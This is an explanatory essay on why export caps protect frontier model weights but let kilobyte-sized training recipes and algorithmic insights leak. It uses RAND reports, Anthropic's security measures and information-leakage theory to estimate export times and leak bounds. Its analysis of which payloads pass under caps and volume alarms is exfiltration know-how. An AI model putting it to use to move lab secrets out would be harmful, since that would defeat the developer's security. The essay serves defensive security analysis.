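# Why limits on exported data do not stop training recipes and algorithmic insights from leaking

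## How export caps protect model weights, and the argument that they miss small leaks

An export cap, also called an egress bandwidth cap, limits how many bytes may leave a closed computing environment in a given time. AI developers use these caps to protect the weights of their most advanced models, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any of its time, fill about a terabyte (a trillion bytes), so a thief who can move data out only very slowly would need years to steal them. But a design choice, or a discovery about what a model can do, may take up only a few kilobytes, and a cap that lets researchers do any work at all seems bound to let that much through. How much this matters depends on how valuable the leaked information is, who can learn it and who can use it.

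### Weights, and the closed environments that hold them

A language model begins training as a very long list of more or less arbitrary numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and the final numbers are the model's weights. Their size on disk is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one, so two trillion weights take up one terabyte at half a byte each and four terabytes at two bytes each.

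Model weights are worth stealing because, according to RAND (2024), they combine the results of a developer's spending on computing, data and algorithms. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about thirty security and AI experts for its report, which cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that spending. He still needs enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thinks he might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that stolen weights could also let people use a model without the company's safeguards.

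Much research, such as retraining a model on new examples or studying its internal calculations, requires access to the model's weights and not just the text it returns in a chat. Developers therefore can't simply lock the weights away. A weight-holding environment is a closed computing environment in which people can work on the weights but cannot freely copy data out. In one of RAND's designs, it is a server on which researchers can run whatever code they like. They send code and data in through one channel and read their results through another, and the export cap applies to the results channel.

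Most of the people who work in such a place are the developer's own staff. Access may also be needed by outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, and by academic researchers, who study how models work internally. The arrangement appeals to developers because they can admit these people without giving them a copy of the weights.

There is disagreement over how many people should have access, and which people. At the third of its five security levels, RAND suggests that about 100 people might have capped access and that no outside service should have access to the weights. At the fourth level, it wants a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected setup around them. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the list to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. For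 evaluators, at least, practice seems to be moving towards more access. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's safety roadmap refers to a recent commitment to embed independent evaluators, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators typically have.

### Why a cap suits something so large

Suppose an environment holds a 1 TB model and its operator lets 100 MB of data out each week. That is enough for many kinds of research, since a week's charts, logs and notes can fit in it. A thief who used the whole allowance for weights would need 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years, to get the full model out.

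The real margin is smaller because, as RAND warns, a thief may not need every byte. Models often work decently with only four bits of precision per weight, and part of a model, perhaps a quarter of it, might already give dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. In the example, a tenfold reduction cuts the time needed to about 19 years, which is still much longer than the two or three years before the model becomes obsolete.

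RAND's recommended limits vary by security level. Level 3 aims to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 aims to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups, and level 5 aims to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, though in 2024 RAND thought level 5 was out of reach. The times in the table are simple calculations for a 1 TB model and, in the last column, for a thief who needs only a tenth of it.

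| Limit on outbound data | Most that can leave in a year | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB a week | 5.2 GB | 192 years | 19 years |
| RAND, level 3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| RAND, level 3: 1 GB a month, one researcher | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| The same quota, 50 researchers together | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| RAND, level 4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
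| RAND, level 5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

Two of these rows look oddly weak. A quota of 1 GB a month is harmless if one researcher has it, but much less so if fifty researchers cooperate or an intruder controls fifty accounts, so RAND also sets a hard limit on how many accounts receive a quota. The level 5 figure is generous because other controls provide most of the protection. The network has no outside connection, several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, and RAND expects such exports to be rare.

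Where the limit is enforced matters as much as its value. If software inside the environment counts the outgoing data, an intruder who takes over that software can turn the counting off. At level 4, RAND therefore recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more than a certain amount of data, and applying it to every continuous connection between the protected environment and the outside. The limit then holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside.

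None of this carries over well to a data centre that serves customers, because its operator cannot set the cap below the volume of legitimate replies. One rough estimate from 2026 puts OpenAI's text output at about 1 TB a day, which is also about the size of a frontier model. In the worst case, a cap at that level would delay a thief by only a day. If all that text came from one site, it would use up RAND's level 4 allowance of 50 GB a year in a little over an hour. If ten sites shared it equally, each would use up the allowance in half a day.

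The worst case slightly understates the protection a cap gives. A thief who used the entire outbound channel would leave no room for customers, and somebody would notice a day of failed requests. Text also compresses much further than weights do, to about a tenth of its size in some tests on chatbot conversations, so an operator who compressed everything could tighten the cap perhaps tenfold and extend the theft from one day to ten. For a serving centre, then, a cap gives alarms time to go off and people time to respond. In a research environment with few users and small outputs, it can come close to ruling out the theft of a whole model over the network.

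### From recommendation to practice

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts over output limits. Some called a limit an extremely useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both groups could be right about different settings, because a serving centre differs so much from a research server, though RAND does not explain the disagreement this way.

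Anthropic adopted a version a year later. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights, but did not publish the limits. In its fuller report on these protections, Anthropic calls the control experimental, whereas many of the 100 or more others followed established practice. It describes the control chiefly as a way to detect theft, since unusual outbound traffic can reveal an attempt that security systems can then block. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits over time until it would be very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. It also reported that, as a side benefit, setting up the caps forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

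The caps were one of several protections in the standard. Any Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must also give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and what the company calls basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, or state attackers.

In 2025 Anthropic described caps as a step towards keeping weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. But in May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security would reduce productivity. The prototypes did not have matching physical security. Anthropic also planned to run some models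 for inference (producing answers) in isolated environments in the near future.

### The argument about small leaks

RAND concentrated on weights partly because it judged them easier to protect than a developer's other assets. It notes that a model's architecture is a far smaller piece of information, which can leave over a network or "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it. RAND's design for a sealed room where engineers may handle weights freely also assumes that people cannot carry much out in their memories or on paper, which is plainly true for a terabyte of numbers. RAND also doubts that 1 percent of a model's weights, or any information about the weights of that size, is useful enough to need protection, though it adds that the field is young and that this may change. One percent of a terabyte is 10 GB, which can hold an enormous amount of text.

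In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguishes model weights from "algorithmic secrets". He thinks the secrets need protection sooner, because developers are working out the important methods now, whereas the weights that will really matter do not exist yet. Some people at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour of conversation would be enough to give a competitor their firm's whole advantage, and he believes many AI secrets could be passed on in a similarly short talk. This is an analogy rather than a measured case. Aschenbrenner advocates much tighter security against China, and he thinks the secrets can be kept by vetting and monitoring the people who know them.

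In the premises below, "insight" means any of three kinds of knowledge. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system (RAND returned to these in a separate report in 2026). A training recipe is the set of choices that produces a model: its architecture, the settings its developers fix before training, the proportions of different kinds of data, and the order of the training stages. A behavioural observation is something a person learns by watching the model, such as that it can do a certain task. Capability diffusion means the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI from its first holders to others.

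1. **Size.** Some insights take only kilobytes to write down.
2. **Budget.** Any cap that permits research lets kilobytes out.
3. **Worth.** Some of these small insights raise the capability of an AI system a great deal.
4. **Access.** Someone who works beside the weights can learn some of these small and valuable insights there.
5. **Use.** A recipient can act on what that person passes on, and would not soon have had it anyway.

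**Conclusion.** Export caps hinder the theft of weights, but they do not stop capability diffusion through knowledge.

The argument works only if a single insight satisfies every premise. A trick that fits in a sentence but improves nothing does not support it, nor does an excellent data set that runs to terabytes or a brilliant method known only to a team in another building. The premise that the recipient can use the insight also contains two claims: that he has the computers and skilled people to apply it, and that he would not soon have learned it anyway, for example from a paper published the next month. If either is false, the leak does little harm.

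The argument holds even without a spy. An evaluator who takes a new job, or an academic who publishes an honest paper, can spread an insight as surely as a thief can, and the byte count will look the same in each case. The conclusion is not a reason to remove a cap, since a developer could accept all five premises and still want the 192 years of protection it gives the weights.

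## What training recipes and algorithmic insights are, and how many bytes they take

The argument about small leaks starts from the claim that some insights take only kilobytes to write down. Anyone can test this for a particular insight by writing it out and counting the characters. Deciding what counts as an insight is harder, because an engineer's hunch, a prompt and a small file of weights are all compact, but not all of them belong in the argument.

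### RAND's definition

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is RAND's July 2026 follow-up to its report on model weights. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers both ideas and their implementations, such as a sentence describing a new way to train a model and the program that does it. It is deliberately broad and includes any know-how that could meaningfully speed up an outsider's progress.

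The researchers sort insights by the stage at which developers use them. Training-time insights concern the main training run and the preparation for it. One example is the discovery that developers with a fixed computing budget could often do better by training a smaller model on more text. Post-training insights improve a model after that run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better at producing answers. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

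The categories overlap. RAND lists chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) under both post-training and inference. The overlap matters little in practice because RAND does not assign protections by category. The same insight may exist in code, in documents and in people's memories, and each form needs its own protection.

RAND excludes computing power, raw datasets and finished models, including their weights. It also excludes public knowledge about machine learning, such as backpropagation (the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight), unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

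Six properties describe how exposed an insight is and how attractive it is to a thief.

| Property | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How complex is the insight? | One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a large engineering system |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | Every extra employee or contractor who works with it adds to the risk of a leak |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | Stealing source code takes different methods from getting an expert to talk |
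| Observability | Can outsiders detect it? | Anyone can notice that a model reasons before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | A narrow technique attracts less interest |
| Shelf life | How long does it give an advantage? | Some advantages last weeks and others years, until rivals find the same thing or something better |

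An export cap limits only one of these properties, size, and only when the insight leaves as data through the channel the cap covers.

### Recipes, data mixtures and observations

A training recipe is a set of insights. Its architecture, hyperparameters and data mixture are training-time insights, and its later stages usually fall under post-training. RAND points out that a recipe can exist in code, internal documents and its developers' heads at the same time, so a thief can copy the code, take a document or get a developer to talk. In one of RAND's hypothetical scenarios, an employee at a careless company pastes an entire recipe into a chat channel, including its techniques, its hyperparameters and the analysis behind them.

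The data mixture is a borderline case, because RAND's definition excludes raw data but includes methods of choosing and cleaning it. RAND's examples include The Pile, a public collection of 800 GB of text, although the text itself looks like the kind of dataset the definition excludes. The sensible reading is that the insight is how the sources were chosen and the duplicates removed. A list of ten sources with a percentage beside each takes about 400 bytes, and someone who already has similar text can follow it without receiving any of the 800 GB.

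Behavioural observations fit less neatly. If a researcher discovers that phrasing a request a certain way brings out a hidden ability, that is an inference insight, because others can use the technique. Merely seeing that a model can do a task gives the researcher a fact but no method. But competitors who learn that fact may no longer have to wonder whether the goal is achievable, so it might still pass RAND's broader test of know-how that speeds up progress. The argument about small leaks covers both findings, which makes it slightly broader than RAND's definition.

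### Five hard cases

"Reinforcement learning on checkable problems" is 44 characters long. It means giving a model problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as sums or programming tasks with tests, and rewarding it for getting them right. Everyone in the field now knows this, so it is no longer an insight in RAND's sense. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, published a paper in January 2025 on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. But the phrase would have qualified when only a few people knew that the method worked. RAND makes a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had obtained its core techniques before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained. The 44-character phrase would still have been only part of the recipe, since it leaves out which problems to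 use and how long to train on them.

Most prompts, such as a request to summarise an email, are not insights. But RAND's examples of insights include "let's think step by step", a 24-character addition that changes how some models tackle a problem. *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, includes prompts and prompt libraries among the things that may contain valuable know-how and that a company can protect as trade secrets. A reasonable test is whether the prompt carries a method that works on new problems.

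A **fine-tuning adapter** is a small set of extra weights that changes how a finished model behaves. One popular method, low-rank adaptation, stores the change to each large table of weights as two thin tables whose matrix product is the full change. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, hold about 131,000 in total. At two bytes per number, an adapter that changes 128 tables of the larger size takes about 34 MB.

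The method is on RAND's list of insights, but the adapter itself is not an insight, because it consists of weights. It would still use only about a third of a week's allowance under a cap of 100 MB a week. According to Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, an outsider can run trained weights if he also has the architecture, but an adapter needs the original model's weights as well. If those are public, anyone who gets the adapter can use it. If they are secret, the thief has to steal them too, which the cap still makes difficult.

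A thousand transcripts of a model working through problems would take about 20 MB, if each runs to 3,500 words (about 20 KB). They are data, and RAND's exclusion of raw datasets seems to cover them. But another developer can train a model on them through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". RAND also observes that fairly small, curated datasets can make a model much more reliable in a particular area. So a file of transcripts can pass on part of an ability even if nobody has put the method into words. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, it is not yet settled how courts will treat distillation.

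A person who reads the same transcripts and notices how the model catches its own mistakes has an insight that fits in a paragraph. But it would be a mistake to argue as if that paragraph were as useful as the full 20 MB.

**An engineer's memory of failed runs.** This memory passes RAND's broad test because knowing what failed saves a competitor the cost of repeating it, even though a failed run is hardly a technique that improves anything. Seger and colleagues note that someone who receives the best hyperparameters can skip the expensive search for them. A list of bad settings would shorten that search too. Fifty failures at 80 characters each come to 4 KB.

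The engineer could not put everything they know into that list. Seger and colleagues treat tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, as a separate component of an AI system, and consider it often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. The 4 KB therefore covers only what the engineer can put into words. The rest has no size in bytes, and the engineer takes it home every evening without sending it through any channel that a cap could limit.

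### Counting the bytes

Adam makes a good test case because it is short, complete and public. It is an optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight at every step of training, and RAND includes it among its examples of training insights. Here is the basic rule:

```
m = v = 0
for t = 1, 2, ...:
    g = gradient(w)
    m = b1*m + (1-b1)*g
    v = b2*v + (1-b2)*g*g
    mh = m / (1 - b1**t)
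    vh = v / (1 - b2**t)
    w = w - lr * mh / (sqrt(vh) + eps)
```

The gradient, `g`, measures how the model's error changes as each weight `w` changes. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (`m`) and of their squares (`v`), and corrects both for having started at zero. It then moves each weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, multiplied by the learning rate `lr`. The eight lines take fewer than 200 bytes. A competent programmer would also need values for four settings, which take perhaps another 40 bytes.

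Files from published models give real sizes for other kinds of insight, such as a model's architecture. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually include a configuration file that describes the architecture. The configuration file for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, released in 2025, is about 2 KB, while the weights are about 65 GB, roughly 31 million times as large. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from 2026, has a handful of files between 170 bytes and 13.1 KB alongside dozens of weight files of 13.9 GB each.

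The table puts these figures beside some estimates. The estimates are simple multiplications with assumed lengths and do not describe particular files.

| Item | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Reinforcement learning on checkable problems" | 44 bytes | Count |
| Adam in pseudocode | Under 200 bytes | Count of the lines above |
| Shorter configuration file for gpt-oss-120b | 377 bytes | OpenAI's file list |
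| Data mixture with ten sources | 400 bytes | Estimate: 40 bytes a line |
| Main configuration file for gpt-oss-120b | 2.09 KB | OpenAI's file list |
| Training configuration with 200 settings | 8 KB | Estimate: 40 bytes a setting |
| Text of a 50-page technical report | 150 KB | Estimate: 3,000 characters a page |
| Training pipeline of 40,000 lines | 1.6 MB | Estimate: 40 bytes a line |
| DeepSeek's V4 technical report, as a complete PDF | 4.48 MB | DeepSeek's file list |
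| 1,000 reasoning transcripts | 20 MB | Estimate: 20 KB each |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 34 MB | Estimate: the example above |
| Weights of gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | Sum of the 15 files in OpenAI's list |

The 2 KB configuration file is only one part of a recipe, because it describes the finished model's architecture but not the data mixture, learning rate or order of training stages. A full recipe would probably consist of the training configuration and some pages of explanation, which would take tens of kilobytes. If the recipient also needed the developer's own software to carry out the recipe, the total would rise to megabytes.

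Some of these files are short because the recipient already has the rest of the information. Two configuration files for the same OpenAI model differ in size by a factor of more than five, presumably because the program that reads the shorter one already contains more of the details. Similarly, someone who trains models for a living can understand "reinforcement learning on checkable problems" without further explanation, but anyone else would need a textbook to understand it.

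The result of a search can be especially compact. Suppose a developer has twenty settings to choose and ten plausible values for each. A twenty-digit number is enough to identify the best of the 10^20 possible combinations. Developers don't try every combination, but they may still use a great deal of computing power to find a good one. However much they use, the result fits in twenty bytes, as long as the recipient has the same list of options. So the first premise holds most clearly when the recipient is another skilled developer.

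### One kilobyte a month

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) bases a measure of security on this difference in size. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race towards very advanced AI. The measure ranks everything a developer has learned in the past month by usefulness and takes the top 10 KB, which is about 1,700 words and might be code or plain language. Security fails if an attacker gets more than 1 KB of it, about a paragraph. A developer reaches a given security level if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing this against attackers of the corresponding strength. The equivalent test for weights is whether the attacker can steal a frontier model in under two months.

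Dean compares 1 KB a month for secrets with 2 TB a month for weights, and says that stealing secrets requires "around a million times" less bandwidth. His figures imply a much larger ratio:

2 TB ÷ 1 KB = 2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2,000,000,000

The ratio is two billion. It would be a million only if the leaked secrets filled 2 MB. Even if the theft of the weights were spread over the full two months, at 1 TB a month, the ratio would still be a billion. The error makes Dean's point look weaker than it is. Under a cap of 100 MB a week, more than 400,000 leaks of 1 KB each could leave in a month.

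The thresholds are definitions, not measurements. Dean does not show that a month's most valuable knowledge fits in 10 KB, and it's hard to see how anyone could produce the ranking, since a developer often learns only much later which result mattered. The measure also treats the top ten kilobytes alike, although one might contain the key idea and another a table that means nothing without it. It is still more useful for this purpose than a count of total bytes, because it makes the defender ask which information got out.

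### Large insights, and valuable ones

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot assume that only the large insights are worth protecting. Their main example is the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which is a compact enough idea that someone could have leaked it in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding is a judgement informed by a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, not the result of scoring a long list of insights for size and value. It does not imply that the most valuable secrets are always small.

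Some insights are large. RAND's example is a custom-built training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, and the researchers regard such systems as inherently harder to steal. A 40,000-line pipeline is too long to pass on in conversation. But at 1.6 MB, it could be exported in four hours under the limit of 400 KB an hour that RAND recommends for weights at its third security level.

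## What a limit on bits guarantees and what it does not

The second premise of the argument about small leaks is that any cap that permits research lets kilobytes out. This is easy to check, since a cap of 100 MB a week allows 100,000 kilobytes. It is harder to say what a limit on bits guarantees to the operator who sets it, or whether a much lower limit could protect recipes as well as weights. Computer scientists worked on both questions for decades before frontier models existed.

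### Channel capacity and the small message criterion

Research on measuring leaks has mostly dealt with covert channels, which are paths through a computer system that carry information although the designers never intended them to. An export cap limits an intended path, but the problem of measuring a leak is the same. The traditional measure is channel capacity, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. It is the highest rate at which a sender can pass information through a channel within a given tolerance for errors. An export channel copies files faithfully, so its capacity equals the cap. A cap of 100 MB a week is about 1,300 bits a second.

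Guidelines for American defence computers in the 1980s classed a covert channel of 100 bits a second as fast, and one of less than 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. At 1 bit a second, stealing a terabyte takes about 250,000 years, but stealing a 512-bit encryption key takes under nine minutes and stealing a 30 KB training recipe takes less than three days.

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows that a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. It describes a channel that carries one bit per use, without error. The first use takes one tick of the clock and each later use takes twice as long as the one before, so sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks. The channel's capacity is zero because its average rate falls towards zero as the message grows. If a tick is one second, 40 bits take about 35,000 years, but the first four arrive in 15 seconds. Another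 example in the paper is a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards, which also has zero capacity.

Capacity describes the long run, so it suits an owner who worries about very long files leaving over a long time, but it can mislead an owner whose secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which states what the owner will tolerate for a short message in terms of its length in bits, the time it takes to get out, and the fidelity with which it arrives. They wanted owners to use it alongside capacity and to tighten it for more sensitive material. They did not recommend any values, so the criterion helps an owner state a requirement but not meet it.

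Some secrets need more fidelity than others. Weights can lose much of their precision and still work, while one wrong digit in a recipe's learning rate might ruin a training run. Dean's limit of 1 KB a month for AI secrets is effectively a small message criterion. It sets a length and a period and adds a ranking by usefulness, but it does not specify fidelity.

Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguished fixed-source from continuous-source systems. Security fails in a fixed-source system as soon as a channel can carry some small, fixed amount of information, but in a continuous-source system only if the channel can sustain a high enough rate. They argued that Shannon's capacity is a poor measure of risk for fixed-source systems in particular.

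Weights belong with the continuous sources because, although finite, they are so large that a thief needs a sustained flow of data to get a useful amount. An export cap limits the rate of that flow, which makes it the wrong kind of measure for a recipe, a small fixed secret. Developers keep producing new insights, and a rival would need a steady flow to get all of them. But each insight is also a small fixed secret, and the rival can benefit from the first one without waiting for the rest.

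### Putting a value on a leak

Neither capacity nor message length accounts for what the recipient does with the information. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) presents a measure that does. The paper belongs to quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that calculates how much a system's outputs reveal about its secrets.

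The recipient does not know the secret x, but he assigns a probability p(x) to each value it might have. These probabilities are his prior. He can choose among several actions w, and a gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of action w when the secret is x. The prior vulnerability is the expected gain from his best action before anything leaks:

```
V_before = max over w of [ sum over x of p(x) g(w, x) ]
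```

Suppose a developer has found that only one of eight candidate designs for a model works. An outsider knows the eight candidates but not which one works, and he has time to try just one. His gain is 1 if he picks the working design and 0 otherwise. Each choice is equally likely to succeed, so the prior vulnerability is 1/8.

Now a message y reaches him. C(x, y) is the probability of that message when the secret is x. He chooses the best action for each message he might receive, and the average of his expected gains over all the messages is the posterior vulnerability:

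```
V_after = sum over y of max over w of [ sum over x of p(x) C(x, y) g(w, x) ]
```

If the message reveals whether the working design is among the first four or the last four, the recipient's chance of picking correctly rises from 1/8 to 1/4. These two chances are the vulnerabilities before and after the message. The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them, which is 2, so the g-leakage is one bit.

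Other gain functions describe other kinds of recipients. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives the example of an attacker who may make several guesses and gains if any is right. With three guesses, the outsider starts with a 3/8 chance of success, and the one-bit message raises it to 3/4. A gain function can also reward an attacker for coming close to the secret or learning only part of it.

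### The bound

A result in the 2012 paper, known as the Miracle Theorem, implies that k leaked bits multiply a recipient's expected gain by at most 2^k. This holds for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

The proof is that a recipient could guess the message instead of receiving it. A k-bit message has 2^k possible values, so if he picks one at random and acts on it, he has a 1 in 2^k chance of picking the real message and gaining as much as if he had received it. If he guesses wrong, his gain is at least zero. Guessing therefore gives him at least 1/2^k of the gain he would expect with the message, so the message cannot multiply his expected gain by more than 2^k.

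An operator can rely on this guarantee without knowing who the thief is, what he already knows or what he wants. That is an advantage because the uses of information change. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which seems harmless until medical researchers link diet to a disease. They also prove that if the leaked bits concern one subject and the thief cares about another, the leak cannot help him by more than the channel's capacity allows, whatever connection he later discovers between the two.

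*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a closely related information-theoretic quantity called maximal leakage. It measures the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of correctly guessing any feature of a secret.

The condition about negative gains matters in practice because trials cost money. Suppose the outsider values the working design at $30 million and each trial costs $10 million. An uninformed search costs more than the design is worth to him, so he doesn't start, and his expected profit is zero. If three bits tell him which design works, he runs one trial and makes $20 million, which is not a multiple of zero. The proof fails because a recipient who acts on a made-up message can now lose money. When the gains are economic, Alvim and colleagues recommend using the difference between the two vulnerabilities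 instead of the ratio. A thief can use the difference to judge whether the attack is worth its cost.

The bound also limits only the outsider's average chance of success over all the messages he might receive. Suppose he receives one bit, which reveals whether design 5 is the one that works. Seven times in eight the answer is no, and his chance of picking correctly rises only from 1/8 to 1/7. One time in eight the answer is yes, and he is certain. His average chance is 1/4, exactly twice what it was, so the bound holds, even though a yes multiplies his chance by eight. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, point out that a measure over all possible runs is suitable for deciding whether to operate a system at all, but monitoring a particular run requires a different measure. An operator who reviews one export after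 the event can't infer from its size that it did little harm.

A recipient who dislikes risk can benefit by more than the bound. Suppose his satisfaction grows with the square root of his winnings, so that a 1/8 chance of a prize is worth only 1/64 of the prize to him. Three bits that make the prize certain multiply the value of his position by 64, although the bound for three bits is 8. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) covers such cases by letting the adversary average his gains in other ways, and finds that leakage can then exceed the usual limit.

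### Trillions of bits, and three

The weights of a 1 TB model are 8 trillion bits. If a thief gains only from an exact copy and can only guess each bit, his chance of success is 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion. A week's allowance of 100 MB is 800 million bits, which by the bound can multiply his chance by at most 2 to the power of 800 million. His chance is then at most 2 to the power of minus 7.9992 trillion, which is effectively zero. Real weights are less random than this and a thief can use a rough copy, but his chance stays negligible even if we divide their size by ten, as RAND does.

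With the same cap of 800 million bits, the bound allows the recipient's chance of choosing correctly among the eight designs to rise by a factor of up to 2 to the power of 800 million. That guarantees nothing, because the chance starts at 1/8 and cannot exceed 1. Identifying one of eight designs takes only three bits, so the bound guarantees something only if the cap is below three bits.

Alvim and colleagues give the example of a database that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and a program that reveals one user's password. An attacker who wants the whole database had a chance of 2^−10000 and now has 2^−9990, so he is hardly better off. An attacker who needs only one account, no matter whose, had a chance of about one in a thousand and is now certain to get in. In both cases the leak is 10 bits and the attacker's chance of success rises by a factor of 1,024. A 10-bit limit therefore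 protects the database as a whole but is worthless against an attacker who needs only one account.

The calculation also assumes that the thief wants that particular file. If he would accept any equally good model, he starts with a better chance than 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion, because he can train one. With enough computers and data, he can use a leaked recipe to produce a different file with similar abilities. A cap can therefore make stealing the weights hopeless while still allowing a recipe of a few kilobytes to leak.

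### Eight designs at $10 million each

Now suppose the outsider keeps trying designs until he finds the one that works, at $10 million per trial. With no information, he is equally likely to find it on any of the eight trials, so he can expect to need (1 + 2 + ... + 8) ÷ 8 = 4.5 trials, which cost $45 million. Three bits are enough to identify the working design among the eight, so with them he needs only one trial, which costs $10 million.

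| Bits received | Designs still possible | Chance that the first trial works | Expected trials | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 4.5 | $45 million |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | $25 million |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | $15 million |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 million |

Each leaked bit doubles the chance that the first trial works, which is the most the bound allows. But the first bit saves $20 million, the second $10 million and the third $5 million, so most of the savings come before the whole secret has leaked. Researchers call the expected number of trials guessing entropy. Alvim and colleagues show that a fall in guessing entropy is a leak measured as a difference, and they suspect that it cannot, in general, be expressed as a ratio. In this example, the leak is 3.5 trials, or $35 million.

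The savings per leaked bit grow with the size of the search. With 1,024 candidates, an uninformed search takes 512.5 trials on average and costs about $5.1 billion. Ten bits, a little more than one byte, can reduce the search to one trial.

Developers don't search quite like this. They test ideas on small models first, several designs may work to some degree, and published papers make some candidates likelier than others. If public knowledge already gave one of the eight designs a 65 percent chance of being right and each of the others 5 percent, trying the likeliest design first would take 2.4 trials on average and cost $24 million, so the leak would save $14 million. The recipient may also doubt the tip. If it has an 80 percent chance of being right, trying the suggested design first and then the other seven takes 1.8 trials on average, or $18 million, which is still $27 million less than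 searching blind. So in this case even a fairly unreliable short message meets any reasonable threshold for fidelity.

These corrections change the size of the saving but not the size of the message, which is all a cap measures. The message is three bits whether a trial costs ten dollars or ten million.

### What a cap does to three sizes of payload

Changing the cap affects recipes, weights and payloads of intermediate size very differently. The table shows how long each payload would take to export if it used the whole allowance at a steady rate. The limits of 1 MB and 10 KB a week are hypothetical and far stricter than what RAND recommends for a research environment.

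| Payload | 100 MB a week | 1 MB a week | 10 KB a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, 30 KB | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 3 weeks |
| Training code, 1.6 MB | 2.7 hours | 11 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 transcripts, 20 MB | 1.4 days | 20 weeks | 38 years |
| Fine-tuning adapter, 34 MB | 2.4 days | 8 months | 65 years |
| 50,000 transcripts, 1 GB | 10 weeks | 19 years | 1,900 years |
| Weights, 1 TB | 192 years | 19,000 years | 1.9 million years |

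**Weights.** A stricter cap only adds years that nobody needs.

Cutting the export limit from 100 MB to 1 MB increases the time needed to export a recipe from three minutes to five hours, which does not protect the recipe. A recipe also takes up so little of a normal week's output that an alarm for unusual volume would not detect it.

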